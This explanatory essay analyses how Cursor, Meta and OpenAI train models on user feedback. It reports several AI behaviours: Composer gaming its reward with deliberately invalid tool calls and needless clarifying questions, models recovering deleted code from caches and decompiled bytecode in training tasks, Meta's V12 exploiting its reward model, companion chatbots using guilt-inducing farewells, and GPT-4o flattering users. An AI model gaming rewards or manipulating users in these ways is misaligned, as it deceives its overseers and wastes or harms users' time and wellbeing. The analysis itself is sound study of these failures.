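
This takes about five hours, so the data comes from the version in training or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy even then and that they need large batches to make progress. They add that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it stops helping.

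Cursor tried the method on Composer 1.5. *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes it as the first Composer's pretrained model with 20 times as much reinforcement learning. In an A/B test, Cursor gave randomly chosen users different versions and compared the results. The test covered Auto, the setting where Cursor picks the model for the user.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
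| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small. If 100 in every 1,000 requests had previously led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave about 97. With this many users, that would still prevent many dissatisfied follow-ups, especially if the gain can be repeated. But Jackson and colleagues give no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error. Nor do they say whether training rewarded these same measures. If it did, the test shows that the training worked as intended but is weaker evidence that users were better off. The fall in latency is the largest change, and shorter waits may themselves have reduced complaints.

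Persistence is probably a better measure than Tab's accept rate because it reflects whether programmers later change their minds. It still favours code that nobody has looked at closely.

Most users currently respond to an edit within an hour. Cursor expects agents to work alone for longer, with users returning only every few hours. Cursor would then get fewer judgements, but each would cover a finished piece of work, and Jackson and colleagues expect this to make the signal clearer. The five-hour cycle would probably need to be longer too.

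### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to exploit its reward at least twice. The first case involved tool calls, the structured messages an agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by sending invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose that success has a reward of 1, failure has a reward of −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call removes the example from the data, which amounts to a reward of 0. Broken calls can therefore become more common without ever earning a positive reward, because each failed honest attempt makes such attempts less likely and broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative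 examples.

In the second, subtler case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous instead of rushing into edits. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never went away, and without intervention the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function until the editing rate was stable. Jackson and colleagues don't specify the change.

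In both cases, Composer learned to take an action that scored zero instead of attempting work that might score below zero. Cursor deliberately gave Tab a zero-scoring option too, because showing no suggestion is often right. But a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug gets nothing from a broken tool call and little from repeated clarifying questions.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step from data collection to reward calculation can have a flaw, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that raises it must be getting better, and each attempt at cheating serves as a bug report.

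That argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. Reward hacking happens exactly when it doesn't, and then a higher score doesn't show that the model has improved. During the episode with the clarifying questions, real users were receiving the questions, but any irritation they felt wasn't enough to stop the reward from favouring asking. Cursor's staff caught the problem by watching the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues don't say who or what detected the problem with the broken tool calls.

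Cursor has also caught cheating in simulations. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which Cursor deleted a feature from a program and the model had to rewrite it. In one, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct an outside company's interface. Cursor found both cases using AI agents as monitoring tools. So simulation scores aren't the only way to detect cheating, and in both settings Cursor found the cheating it reports by looking for it.

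Live users provide measurements that a simulation lacks, such as whether code is still there a day later, and they can cancel if they are fed up. This should help against faults that programmers notice quickly, but it will help much less against a security hole that surfaces after six months, or a test that Composer wrote so that it always passes. Training on live users also exposes them to the model's faults. Composer's pointless questions wasted the time of people who were trying to work, whereas in a simulation they would have wasted computing time.

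### Where Composer gets its style

Composer's style comes only partly from user behaviour. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra rewards for coding style and communication during simulated training, and penalties for habits such as leaving items on a to-do list unfinished. Cursor's researchers also watch the model during training and add rewards to correct unwanted behaviour when it appears. At one stage the model started leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and at another it used the terminal for everything instead of its other tools.

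The researchers also wrote down a view of how long users are willing to wait. They add up a session's tokens, tool calls and turns into a measure of effort, x, and subtract a penalty from the reward:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q set the shape of the curve, but the report does not give their values. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, and the next 12 add only 4. An extra minute therefore adds more to the penalty on a quick fix than on a long job. This is a plausible account of programmers' patience, but Cursor chose it, rather than its users.

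Hand-written style rewards can go wrong as easily as those based on behaviour. Jackson and colleagues mention that a model can split code into absurdly small functions to score well on a complexity measure, much as a web page can score well on a spacing measure by having identical gaps.

The tests Cursor uses to decide whether to release a new version also partly reflect its own taste. CursorBench, the main test, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers, who may not want the same things as a student or a bank. The tasks still resemble real requests more closely than those in public benchmarks do. The median task description has 390 characters, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that Cursor compared, and the median solution changes 181 lines, against 7 to 10. Separate tests score the quality of code and comments, and whether the model leaves the code unchanged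 when the user only asks a question.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more precise way to teach style. A session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and neither a single reward at the end nor a dissatisfied follow-up from the user shows which tokens caused the problem. Cursor now inserts a short hint where the model went wrong, such as a list of the tools that exist, and trains the model to match, without the hint, the next-word probabilities it had with it. Cursor used this method for coding style and for how the model talks to users. It doesn't say how it chooses where to insert hints or who decides what counts as a confusing explanation.

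### From Kimi to Grok

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes for others to download and train further. Cursor left this out of its launch announcement. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed it after users spotted references to Kimi. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's response, which congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

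Cursor's training raised the score on its own benchmark from 36.0 for the base model, Kimi K2.5, to 61.3 for Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, which uses the same base, came third on an independent index of coding agents, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, at about a tenth of the leader's cost per task. Such scores mostly measure whether code works, so they are weak evidence of whether programmers like it.

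Open weights let an application builder bypass the feedback channels. Cursor didn't have to persuade Moonshot to fix anything, and it could keep whatever the model learned from its users. Nothing in Cursor's accounts suggests that Moonshot, which supplied the base model, received any of the programmers' judgements in return.

Cursor has since become part of a model provider. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, under which SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that the acquisition was complete. It presented Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early look at what the two companies could build together.

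Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on November 12. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that, given its experience with Elon Musk's companies, OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. On November 30, SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) notes that Grok Build keeps Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models remain available for now, with no new end date, and that the product still supports models from Anthropic and Google.

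The takeover could give programmers' behaviour a much wider effect. Until now, pressing Tab influenced a model that only Cursor's users had. If SpaceXAI trains Grok on the same records, programmers' choices may also influence a general model that other application builders use. Before the takeover, Cursor said that it and SpaceXAI were training a much larger model with their "combined data and training techniques", but did not say whether that data included what users do in the editor.

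Users have some control over this through Privacy Mode. When it is off, Cursor may train on their prompts, editor actions and code snippets, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*, a third-party record of the company's policy. An undated listing for Cursor in Slack's app directory promised that it would use such data "never for third-party training". That promise offers less protection now that SpaceX owns Cursor and may no longer count as a third party.

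Privacy Mode also affects whose preferences shape the models. Banks and other firms with confidential code have the strongest reason to turn it on, so the training data probably leans toward students, hobbyists and small companies.

### What a missing reaction means

Cursor publishes little about how it interprets ambiguous behaviour, such as when a user neither complains nor keeps the code. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat this ambiguity as a statistical problem, using the example of a user who copies a chatbot's answer. Several of them work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company.

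They assume that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is in a situation where she would copy something. Every answer then belongs to one of four groups, depending on which of these two conditions hold.

| | Would copy a good answer | Wouldn't copy anything |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copies it | No reaction |
| Dislikes the answer | No reaction | No reaction |

Three of the four groups look identical in the logs, which creates two problems. First, the data contains no definite negatives, because a satisfied reader may also copy nothing. Second, some kinds of answer draw reactions more readily than others, which causes selection bias. For example, people copy facts into documents but rarely copy a friendly chat, even if they enjoyed it.

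Suppose that users like half of all factual answers and half of all chat replies, but copy 60% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the chat replies they like. They then copy 30% of all factual answers and 2.5% of all chat replies. A reward model that treats every missing copy as a dislike would rate factual answers twelve times as high as chat replies, and a chatbot trained with it would learn to give encyclopedic answers even to small talk.

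If p is the chance that the user likes an answer and t the chance that she would copy a good one, the chance that she liked an answer she didn't copy is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

This is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, for the factual answers and 0.475/0.975, or about 49%, for the chat replies. A missing copy is therefore fair evidence against a factual answer but almost none against a chat reply.

The researchers' method, ImplicitRM, trains two predictors together, one for p and one for t. At each step, it uses their current estimates to calculate the probability that each uncopied answer belongs to each of the three silent groups. It then trains both predictors on those probabilities instead of firm labels. Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the group probabilities are right.

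That condition is hard to meet because the copy rate in the logs gives only the product of p and t. A copy rate of 30% fits p = 0.5 and t = 0.6 as well as it fits p = 0.6 and t = 0.5. Copy data alone can't distinguish these cases, so the method depends on information already in the predictors, such as what the language model has learned about good answers.

The experiments used three datasets of rated answers, one of them rated by GPT-4, and measured how much of the variation in the ratings each reward model explained. ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for a simple model that counted every missing reaction as a dislike. It led the best rival method by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The correction mattered most when reactions were rare. On one dataset, ImplicitRM led the simple model by about 65 points when users reacted to a tenth of the answers they liked,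 and by about 10 points when they reacted to nine tenths.

However, no user copied anything in these experiments. The researchers took datasets with explicit ratings and hid most of the ratings according to a rule they chose, so they had a true answer to check against. Real users may not follow that rule. The researchers also assume that a copy always means approval, which is doubtful for code. A programmer may accept a suggestion because fixing it is quicker than typing the code from scratch, or paste an answer into a message to a colleague to show how bad it is.

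Missing negative feedback is less of a problem for Tab than for a chatbot, because Tab records a rejection whenever a programmer doesn't take a suggestion it shows. But a programmer may keep typing because she didn't notice a good suggestion, and experienced programmers who type fast may do this more often than beginners. If Cursor counts these missed suggestions as rejections, Tab will learn to make fewer suggestions to people who might have liked them, and beginners' habits will have more influence on what it suggests to everyone.

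### Complaints as training data

Users sometimes give clear negative feedback by complaining. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of about 89,000 ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled the users' reactions. Users showed dissatisfaction in about 12% of the conversations and satisfaction in about 5%. They tend to leave once they have what they want and to explain the problem when they don't.

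DRIFT turns each complaint into a training pair. The answer the user complained about becomes the rejected one. The model being trained then generates a new answer from the conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to do better. This becomes the chosen answer, though nobody checks whether it is better. After a round of DPO, the updated model generates new answers and the process repeats.

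The researchers compared DRIFT with SPIN, which reverses the roles by using answers that satisfied users as the chosen examples and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones. On WildBench, a test made from difficult real requests, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 48.7 before training. Two rounds of DRIFT raised its score to 51.7, while two rounds of SPIN lowered it to 37.9. The researchers suspect that SPIN's fixed set of good answers had become outdated. If the model could already write answers as good as the old ChatGPT ones, training it to avoid its own answers would only make it worse.

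Results on a second test, AlpacaEval 2, are less clear. The same model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 42.7% after a short warm-up on 491 conversations in which a complaint led to a revision that the user liked, and then to 46.6% after training on more than 10,000 bare complaints. After a correction for the AI judge's bias toward long answers, the rate was 39.7% at the start, 42.1% after the warm-up and 42.7% at the end, so most of the gain came from the warm-up and very little from the bare complaints. A company in Cursor's position might benefit from looking for cases in which a programmer complained, got a second version and kept it.

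Even so, the WildBench result suggests that complaints can help on complex tasks, where Liu, Zhang and Choi found no benefit. They trained a model to imitate improved answers, while DRIFT also uses examples of answers to avoid.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Most users neither copy nor complain, but they do read, so their reading behavior can help predict their preferences. Mouse movements and webcam gaze data helped Chang and colleagues predict their 59 workers' preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% from the text alone. Even large language models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed at about chance when they judged only the text.

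Removing the mouse data reduced accuracy more than removing the webcam's gaze data did. This is convenient because a website can record mouse movements without filming anyone. The mouse is informative partly because a long answer overflows its box, so the reader has to move the mouse there to scroll, and the mouse then follows her eyes fairly closely. For short answers, mouse and gaze position were only weakly related, and the predictor relied more on gaze.

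The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight language models with DPO. Answer quality improved by an average of 0.35 on their scale, compared with 0.12 when the predictions came from text alone. The models learned to write more of what people had lingered on with their mouse, and both an AI judge and human annotators scored the results higher.

An answer's position on the page also affected how workers read it. They read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one and looked at different parts of the text depending on its side. A company that treated reading time as approval would therefore reward some answers for their position. Reading habits varied widely, with some workers reading steadily to the end and others barely reading at all, and 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks. A longer look can also mean that a passage is confusing. Attention is a doubtful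 measure of approval even when the reader only wants information, and more so when a product benefits from holding the reader's attention, as with the engagement signals behind Meta's character chatbots.

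## Meta's character chatbots: optimising for engagement

AI Studio is a Meta service where people chat with AI characters that other users created, such as a pirate captain, a fantasy heroine or a supportive friend. Meta (2024) opened it to the American public on July 29, 2024, and let anyone create and share a character. Since August 10, 2026, users have been unable to create or edit characters, but the existing ones remain active on Meta's newer models.

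Meta is both the model provider and the application builder for its character chatbots, and it trained the model using judgements from its paid annotators and users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, released between March 2024 and March 2025. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch and deployed the other eight on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. The stated goal was engagement, meaning how many people chat and how much. Conversations with these characters have no outside check comparable to running a piece of code to see if it works.

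### One cycle of training

Each cycle starts with users' recent conversations with the current version. There are far too many to use, so Meta's software discards those that fail its privacy and safety filters, groups the rest by meaning and drops near-duplicates. Meta then adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the sample is opening turns, since first impressions matter, and no single character supplies more than 3%. Without that cap, a few popular characters could influence how all the others talk.

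Annotators then see a character's description, the conversation so far and two replies, which they rank by how engaging they are. They also flag needless refusals and stock replies, and sometimes rewrite a bad reply. In other sessions, annotators chat with the character and judge each reply as it arrives. In some of these, they mildly provoke the character to test whether it stays in role.

Meta uses the rankings to train two reward models. The pointwise model scores one reply at a time, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The pairwise model takes both replies together and predicts the winner. Only the pointwise model guides reinforcement learning, but Meta uses both to compare versions, so it is more likely to notice a reply that exploits a quirk in one of them.

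The engineers next retrain the chat model, which has 70 billion parameters and starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. They begin with rejection sampling, in which a model writes several replies to a real user's message, the reward model scores them, and the best one becomes an example to imitate if its score is above a threshold. Some of these replies come from versions with 405 billion parameters, which Meta doesn't deploy because they are less efficient to run. A small round of DPO then fixes urgent faults in safety and style. The last stage is reinforcement learning on real conversations.

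Finally, the new version goes into a seven-day A/B test. Meta typically assigns 10% of traffic to the new version and another 10% to the current one. After the launch, a new version came out every three to six weeks, which is slow compared with Cursor's cycle of a few hours.

### Breadth and depth

Nie and colleagues measure engagement in two ways:

breadth = average over all users of (periods in which the user engaged / periods in the test)

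depth = total engagement / number of users who engaged at all

The paper doesn't fully define engagement, but its appendix gives a user's average daily participation and total messages sent as examples. If engagement is measured this way, breadth is the share of days on which people chat, and depth is the number of messages per active user.

Suppose a test group has four users. Ana chats on all seven days and sends 100 messages, Ben sends 4 messages on one day, and the other two never chat. Breadth is (1 + 1/7 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 29%, and depth is 104/2 = 52. If Ben hadn't chatted either, breadth would fall to 25%, but depth would rise to 100. A version that drives away casual users can therefore look much better on depth, which is a good reason to report both.

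Meta reports each result as a lift, the percentage by which the test group's average exceeds the control group's, but doesn't publish the averages. An 8.8% lift in breadth could therefore mean a rise from 10% of days to 10.9%, or from 50% to 54.4%.

### Why users' reactions came second

Meta can't train directly on breadth or depth, because nobody can calculate how a small change in one weight would affect the number of days on which people return. Training needs a score for each reply. Users' reactions are an obvious source for one, and Meta tried five:

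- The user continues the conversation within 10 minutes.
- The user reacts with a "love" emoji.
- The user reacts with a thumbs-up emoji.
- The user reacts with a thumbs-down emoji.
- The user writes feedback about the reply.

For most of these signals, the engineers trained a small model to predict whether a reply would get that reaction. Nie and colleagues found the underlying data noisy even after extensive filtering. Meta could control the quality and mix of annotators' comparisons, so it made annotators' preferences the main reward and treated users' reactions as a supplement.

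Meta kept only "continues" and "thumbs up", the signals that had performed most consistently. In a small study, both closely matched the annotator-based reward model on which versions were better, and their scores rose from V7 to V12. This is weak evidence of their value, because a signal that closely matches the annotators' preferences adds little to them, and V12 turned out to be the version that failed with users.

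The two signals help to rank candidate replies in rejection sampling, where they can only influence the choice among replies that a model has already written. In reinforcement learning, the chat model could gradually learn to write whatever raises its predicted reactions, and Nie and colleagues identify four ways in which this could go wrong:

- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but they do to the concrete answer that follows. The prediction therefore favours long answers over questions. (Cursor's Composer had the opposite problem, because its reward made questions too attractive.)
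- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when replies are full of thanks and good wishes, so training can produce flattery, as it did in OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can then predict reactions by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
- The predictions depend too heavily on the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply.

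Annotators' judgements are noisy too. In one experiment, three people judged each pair of replies. Before training on these judgements, the pointwise reward model matched a randomly chosen annotator 59.0% of the time. Training on the unanimous pairs did not change that figure, but it raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on test pairs where all three annotators agreed. Individual opinions varied too much to reveal the improvement. Training on one randomly chosen opinion per pair worked just as well (71.0%). A company with a limited budget could therefore collect one opinion per pair for training and pay for several only in its test set.

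Meta was still optimising for engagement when it used annotators as judges, because it asked them which reply was more engaging. Their preferences are therefore partly guesses about what will keep somebody else talking.

### Results

Before the launch, human judges preferred each new version to the previous one in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the win rate rose from 38.5% for V2 to 46.2% for V7, so GPT-4o still won most comparisons.

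The table shows the eight versions Meta deployed after the launch, with approximate 95% margins of error for the lifts. The last two columns show how often the pointwise reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's, on users' conversations and on internal ones.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
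| V8 | −0.38% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.73% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.09% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.47% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.12% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.41% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

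Nie and colleagues count 7 of 8 versions as improving on both measures, which is slightly generous because V8's breadth fell. Only four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) improved on both by more than the margin of error. V11 and V14 are still strong results. Active users engaged 18.2% more with V11 than with the version it replaced, and V14 had the largest gain in breadth.

Some of the lifts came from new features. V9 introduced pictures on request, which Nie and colleagues credit with a 1.7% lift in breadth, almost all of V9's gain. In V10, the model began sending pictures unprompted, which they describe as the main driver of engagement in that version. They also caution that model updates don't account for all the growth in engagement after the launch.

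The characters became better at following their descriptions. On deliberately difficult chats, the share of replies that broke the creator's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. Other skills declined. V7 scored 50.5% on a test of hard mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the general Llama model of the same size. On one of two coding tests, V7 scored 66.6% and the general model 86.0%. Few people need these skills in a character chatbot, but a provider that trained its general model this way would weaken it for other application builders.

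### What went wrong with V12

On users' conversations, V12 looked like the best version yet, as the reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. On internal traffic (chats by outside annotators, researchers and content specialists), V12's replies scored higher only 43.7% of the time. The A/B test was consistent with the internal figure, with engagement depth falling by 2.9% and breadth barely changing.

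Nie and colleagues infer that V12 had overfitted to the reward model, meaning that reinforcement learning had pushed it towards kinds of replies that the reward model scored unreliably. The split between the two win rates supports this, because a generally better chatbot should have won on both kinds of traffic. If V12 had improved only at the conversations that users actually have, users should have engaged more.

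Meta kept its test conversations separate from its training conversations, so V12's high scores came from user messages that were not in its training data. By Lambert's distinction, the failure is therefore closer to reward hacking than to ordinary overfitting.

Reward models can go out of date quickly. Meta trained one on annotations up to September 23, 2024. It picked the annotators' favourite in 72.5% of pairs from the latest batch in its training data, but in only 57.2% of pairs from the next batch, less than a month later. For chats that annotators conducted themselves, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance.

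Fresh conversations also made a large difference in reinforcement learning. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the first copy had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the second. Lambert considers the need for on-policy data poorly documented, and this result is useful evidence for it. However, the test concerns only the age of the conversations, because both copies wrote their own replies during training.

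After V12, Meta began to treat a large gap between the two win rates, or an unusually high win rate, as a warning. It also set a ceiling of 65% for the reward model's win rate, with 60% as the ideal.

The ceiling fits Meta's own results poorly. Two of the most successful versions, V11 and V14, exceeded it on user traffic, with 66.5% and 68.1%. V14 came out after Meta had adopted the rule, yet Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 complied. V14 did stay just below the ceiling on the pairwise reward model, at 64.0%. Meta has only one failure to learn from, so it can't tell precisely where the danger begins. The gap between the two kinds of traffic distinguishes V12 more clearly, at 27 percentage points, compared with 11 for V14 and 3 for V11.

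### Emojis, length and stock phrases

To keep its reward models from favouring superficial features, Meta tracks what it calls artefact features, measurable properties of style such as the number of emojis or the presence of a phrase like "I feel like". It compares how often each feature appears in the replies annotators chose and in those they rejected. If 40% of the chosen replies contained an emoji but only 20% of the rejected ones did, the reward model could learn to give emojis a high score regardless of the surrounding text.

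Meta makes the same comparison between the replies that rejection sampling keeps and those it discards, and it checks the chat model's output after each stage of training. It also filters preference pairs by how much the two replies differ in length and number of emojis. Arena handles a similar problem by adjusting its leaderboard scores for style after people vote.

Correcting the reward model alone doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, the engineers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues explain that a language model imitates the style of the conversation so far, and the training conversations were full of emojis. Meta now cleans up those conversations as well.

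The characters overused stock phrases such as "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown" for a similar reason. Meta wrote a program that removes or reduces such phrases in the training examples and conversations. This reduced repetitive phrases in live chats by 60%.

The choice of training conversations can also introduce a bias. Meta first looked for difficult conversations by picking those whose replies had the lowest average reward scores. But long conversations got lower scores regardless of quality, so this method picked role-play and romantic chats four times as often as it should have. Meta then switched to conversations where the scores of different replies varied most, because a better reply is available in those cases.

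Meta also found that its reward model favoured English replies to people who wrote in Hindi. It collected extra preference pairs to correct this.

The monitoring seems to have worked for length. The average reply shrank from 67.8 tokens in V8 to 50.8 in V11 and 40.6 in V14, so the largest gains in engagement didn't come from longer replies. The evidence on emojis is less clear. Nie and colleagues describe a sharp rise in V11 and V12 that later versions reversed, and connect it with V12's failure. In their appendix, however, emojis appear in 15.9% of V11's replies and 16.7% of V12's, less often than in V10 (20.2%) or V1 (27.8%). The appendix has no emoji figures for later versions.

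### Is engagement good for the user?

Nie and colleagues say the service centres on entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they report no measure of users' well-being. There is a reasonable case for using engagement instead. Television writers also try to keep people watching, and because people chat with characters voluntarily, someone who comes back on five days out of seven has probably found something they like.

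The main objection is that people sometimes want more of a thing while enjoying it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using Llama 3.1 70B, the same base model Meta used. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user, at five strengths. 2,028 British adults each talked to one variant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

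In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking variants 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, participants became sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking variants. About 23% of all participants showed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking variant instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will develop this pattern. They found no discernible effect of relationship-seeking on emotional or social health.

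These results matter for Meta's method because its annotators judge single replies and its A/B tests last a week. Both cover the period when a warm, personal style is most attractive. Engagement and attachment also peaked at the same moderate level of relationship-seeking. A company that looks for the most engaging model may therefore choose the one people become most attached to. The share of Meta's characters' replies that had a positive tone did rise from 47.3% in V1 to 63.0% in V8. But Kirk and colleagues studied short, scheduled chats with a general chatbot, so their figures may not apply to role-play characters that people seek out.

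Users can also keep talking for reasons other than enjoyment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells to chatbots in popular companion apps. The chatbots answered 37% of them with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at a secret. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase came from curiosity and anger, not enjoyment.

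A reply of this kind would do well on Meta's "continues" signal, since the user answers within 10 minutes, and her extra messages would add to depth. De Freitas and colleagues didn't examine Meta's characters, and Nie and colleagues list no response measure about goodbyes. The experiments also suggest that manipulation eventually drives users away, because it made participants more inclined to quit the app. A one-week test could easily record the extra messages but end before those users leave.

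Evidence on longer use is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a rival service, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged tended to have lower well-being, apparently mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The indirect effects were very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. This kind of survey also can't rule out that unhappy people withdraw from their friends first and turn to chatbots afterwards.

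Other studies have had different results. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), also about Character.AI, links more intense use to higher well-being, but links use for companionship to lower well-being. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage didn't directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism and the size of a person's social network helped explain it. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, cites research in which some users of the companion app Replika said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

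High engagement can therefore accompany either benefit or harm. Meta's A/B tests are good evidence that people used the characters more, but they can't show whether a user had more fun or stopped seeing her friends.

### Safety rules and their limits

Meta handles safety mostly through filters that are separate from the engagement target. Automatic classifiers check new and edited characters, users' messages, the model's replies and the conversations that Meta samples for training. The system rejects any new character that fails a required rule, and staff review doubtful cases. Meta releases a new model only after it passes automatic tests and withstands testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Meta also removes conversations that contain identifying details before annotators see the data.

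Such filters can stop a reply that breaks a rule, but they can't do much about a series of individually harmless replies that keeps a lonely user awake late into the night. Nie and colleagues report in their appendix that needless refusals on user traffic fell from 48.8% in V9 to 20.4% in V15 (the main text gives lower figures). They don't publish the rate of safety violations for any version, so readers can't tell whether the characters became safer as they became more willing to answer.

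Filters also depend on the rules they enforce. Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reports that an internal document allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. A classifier that enforced these rules perfectly would have let such conversations through. According to Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering teams had approved the document, which covered chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing these conversations after Reuters asked about them.

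New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over harm to children on its platforms revealed more internal documents. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that, according to these documents, Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. Meta accused the state of "cherry picking documents".

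In January 2026, days before the trial, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta planned a version for teenagers with parental controls, limited to topics such as sports and education. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, Meta has since been ordered to pay a total of $942 million in the state. The accompanying reforms apply to Meta's platforms in general and include mandatory time limits for users under 18.

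## OpenAI's GPT-4o update: when thumbs-up data rewarded flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users, or to agree with them when it should correct them. It became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and started withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. One user jokingly asked ChatGPT for its opinion of a plan to open a cafe serving soggy cereal, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report the exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

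OpenAI both trained the model and owned ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. They all got the new personality, whether or not they had ever rated a response.

### One more reward signal

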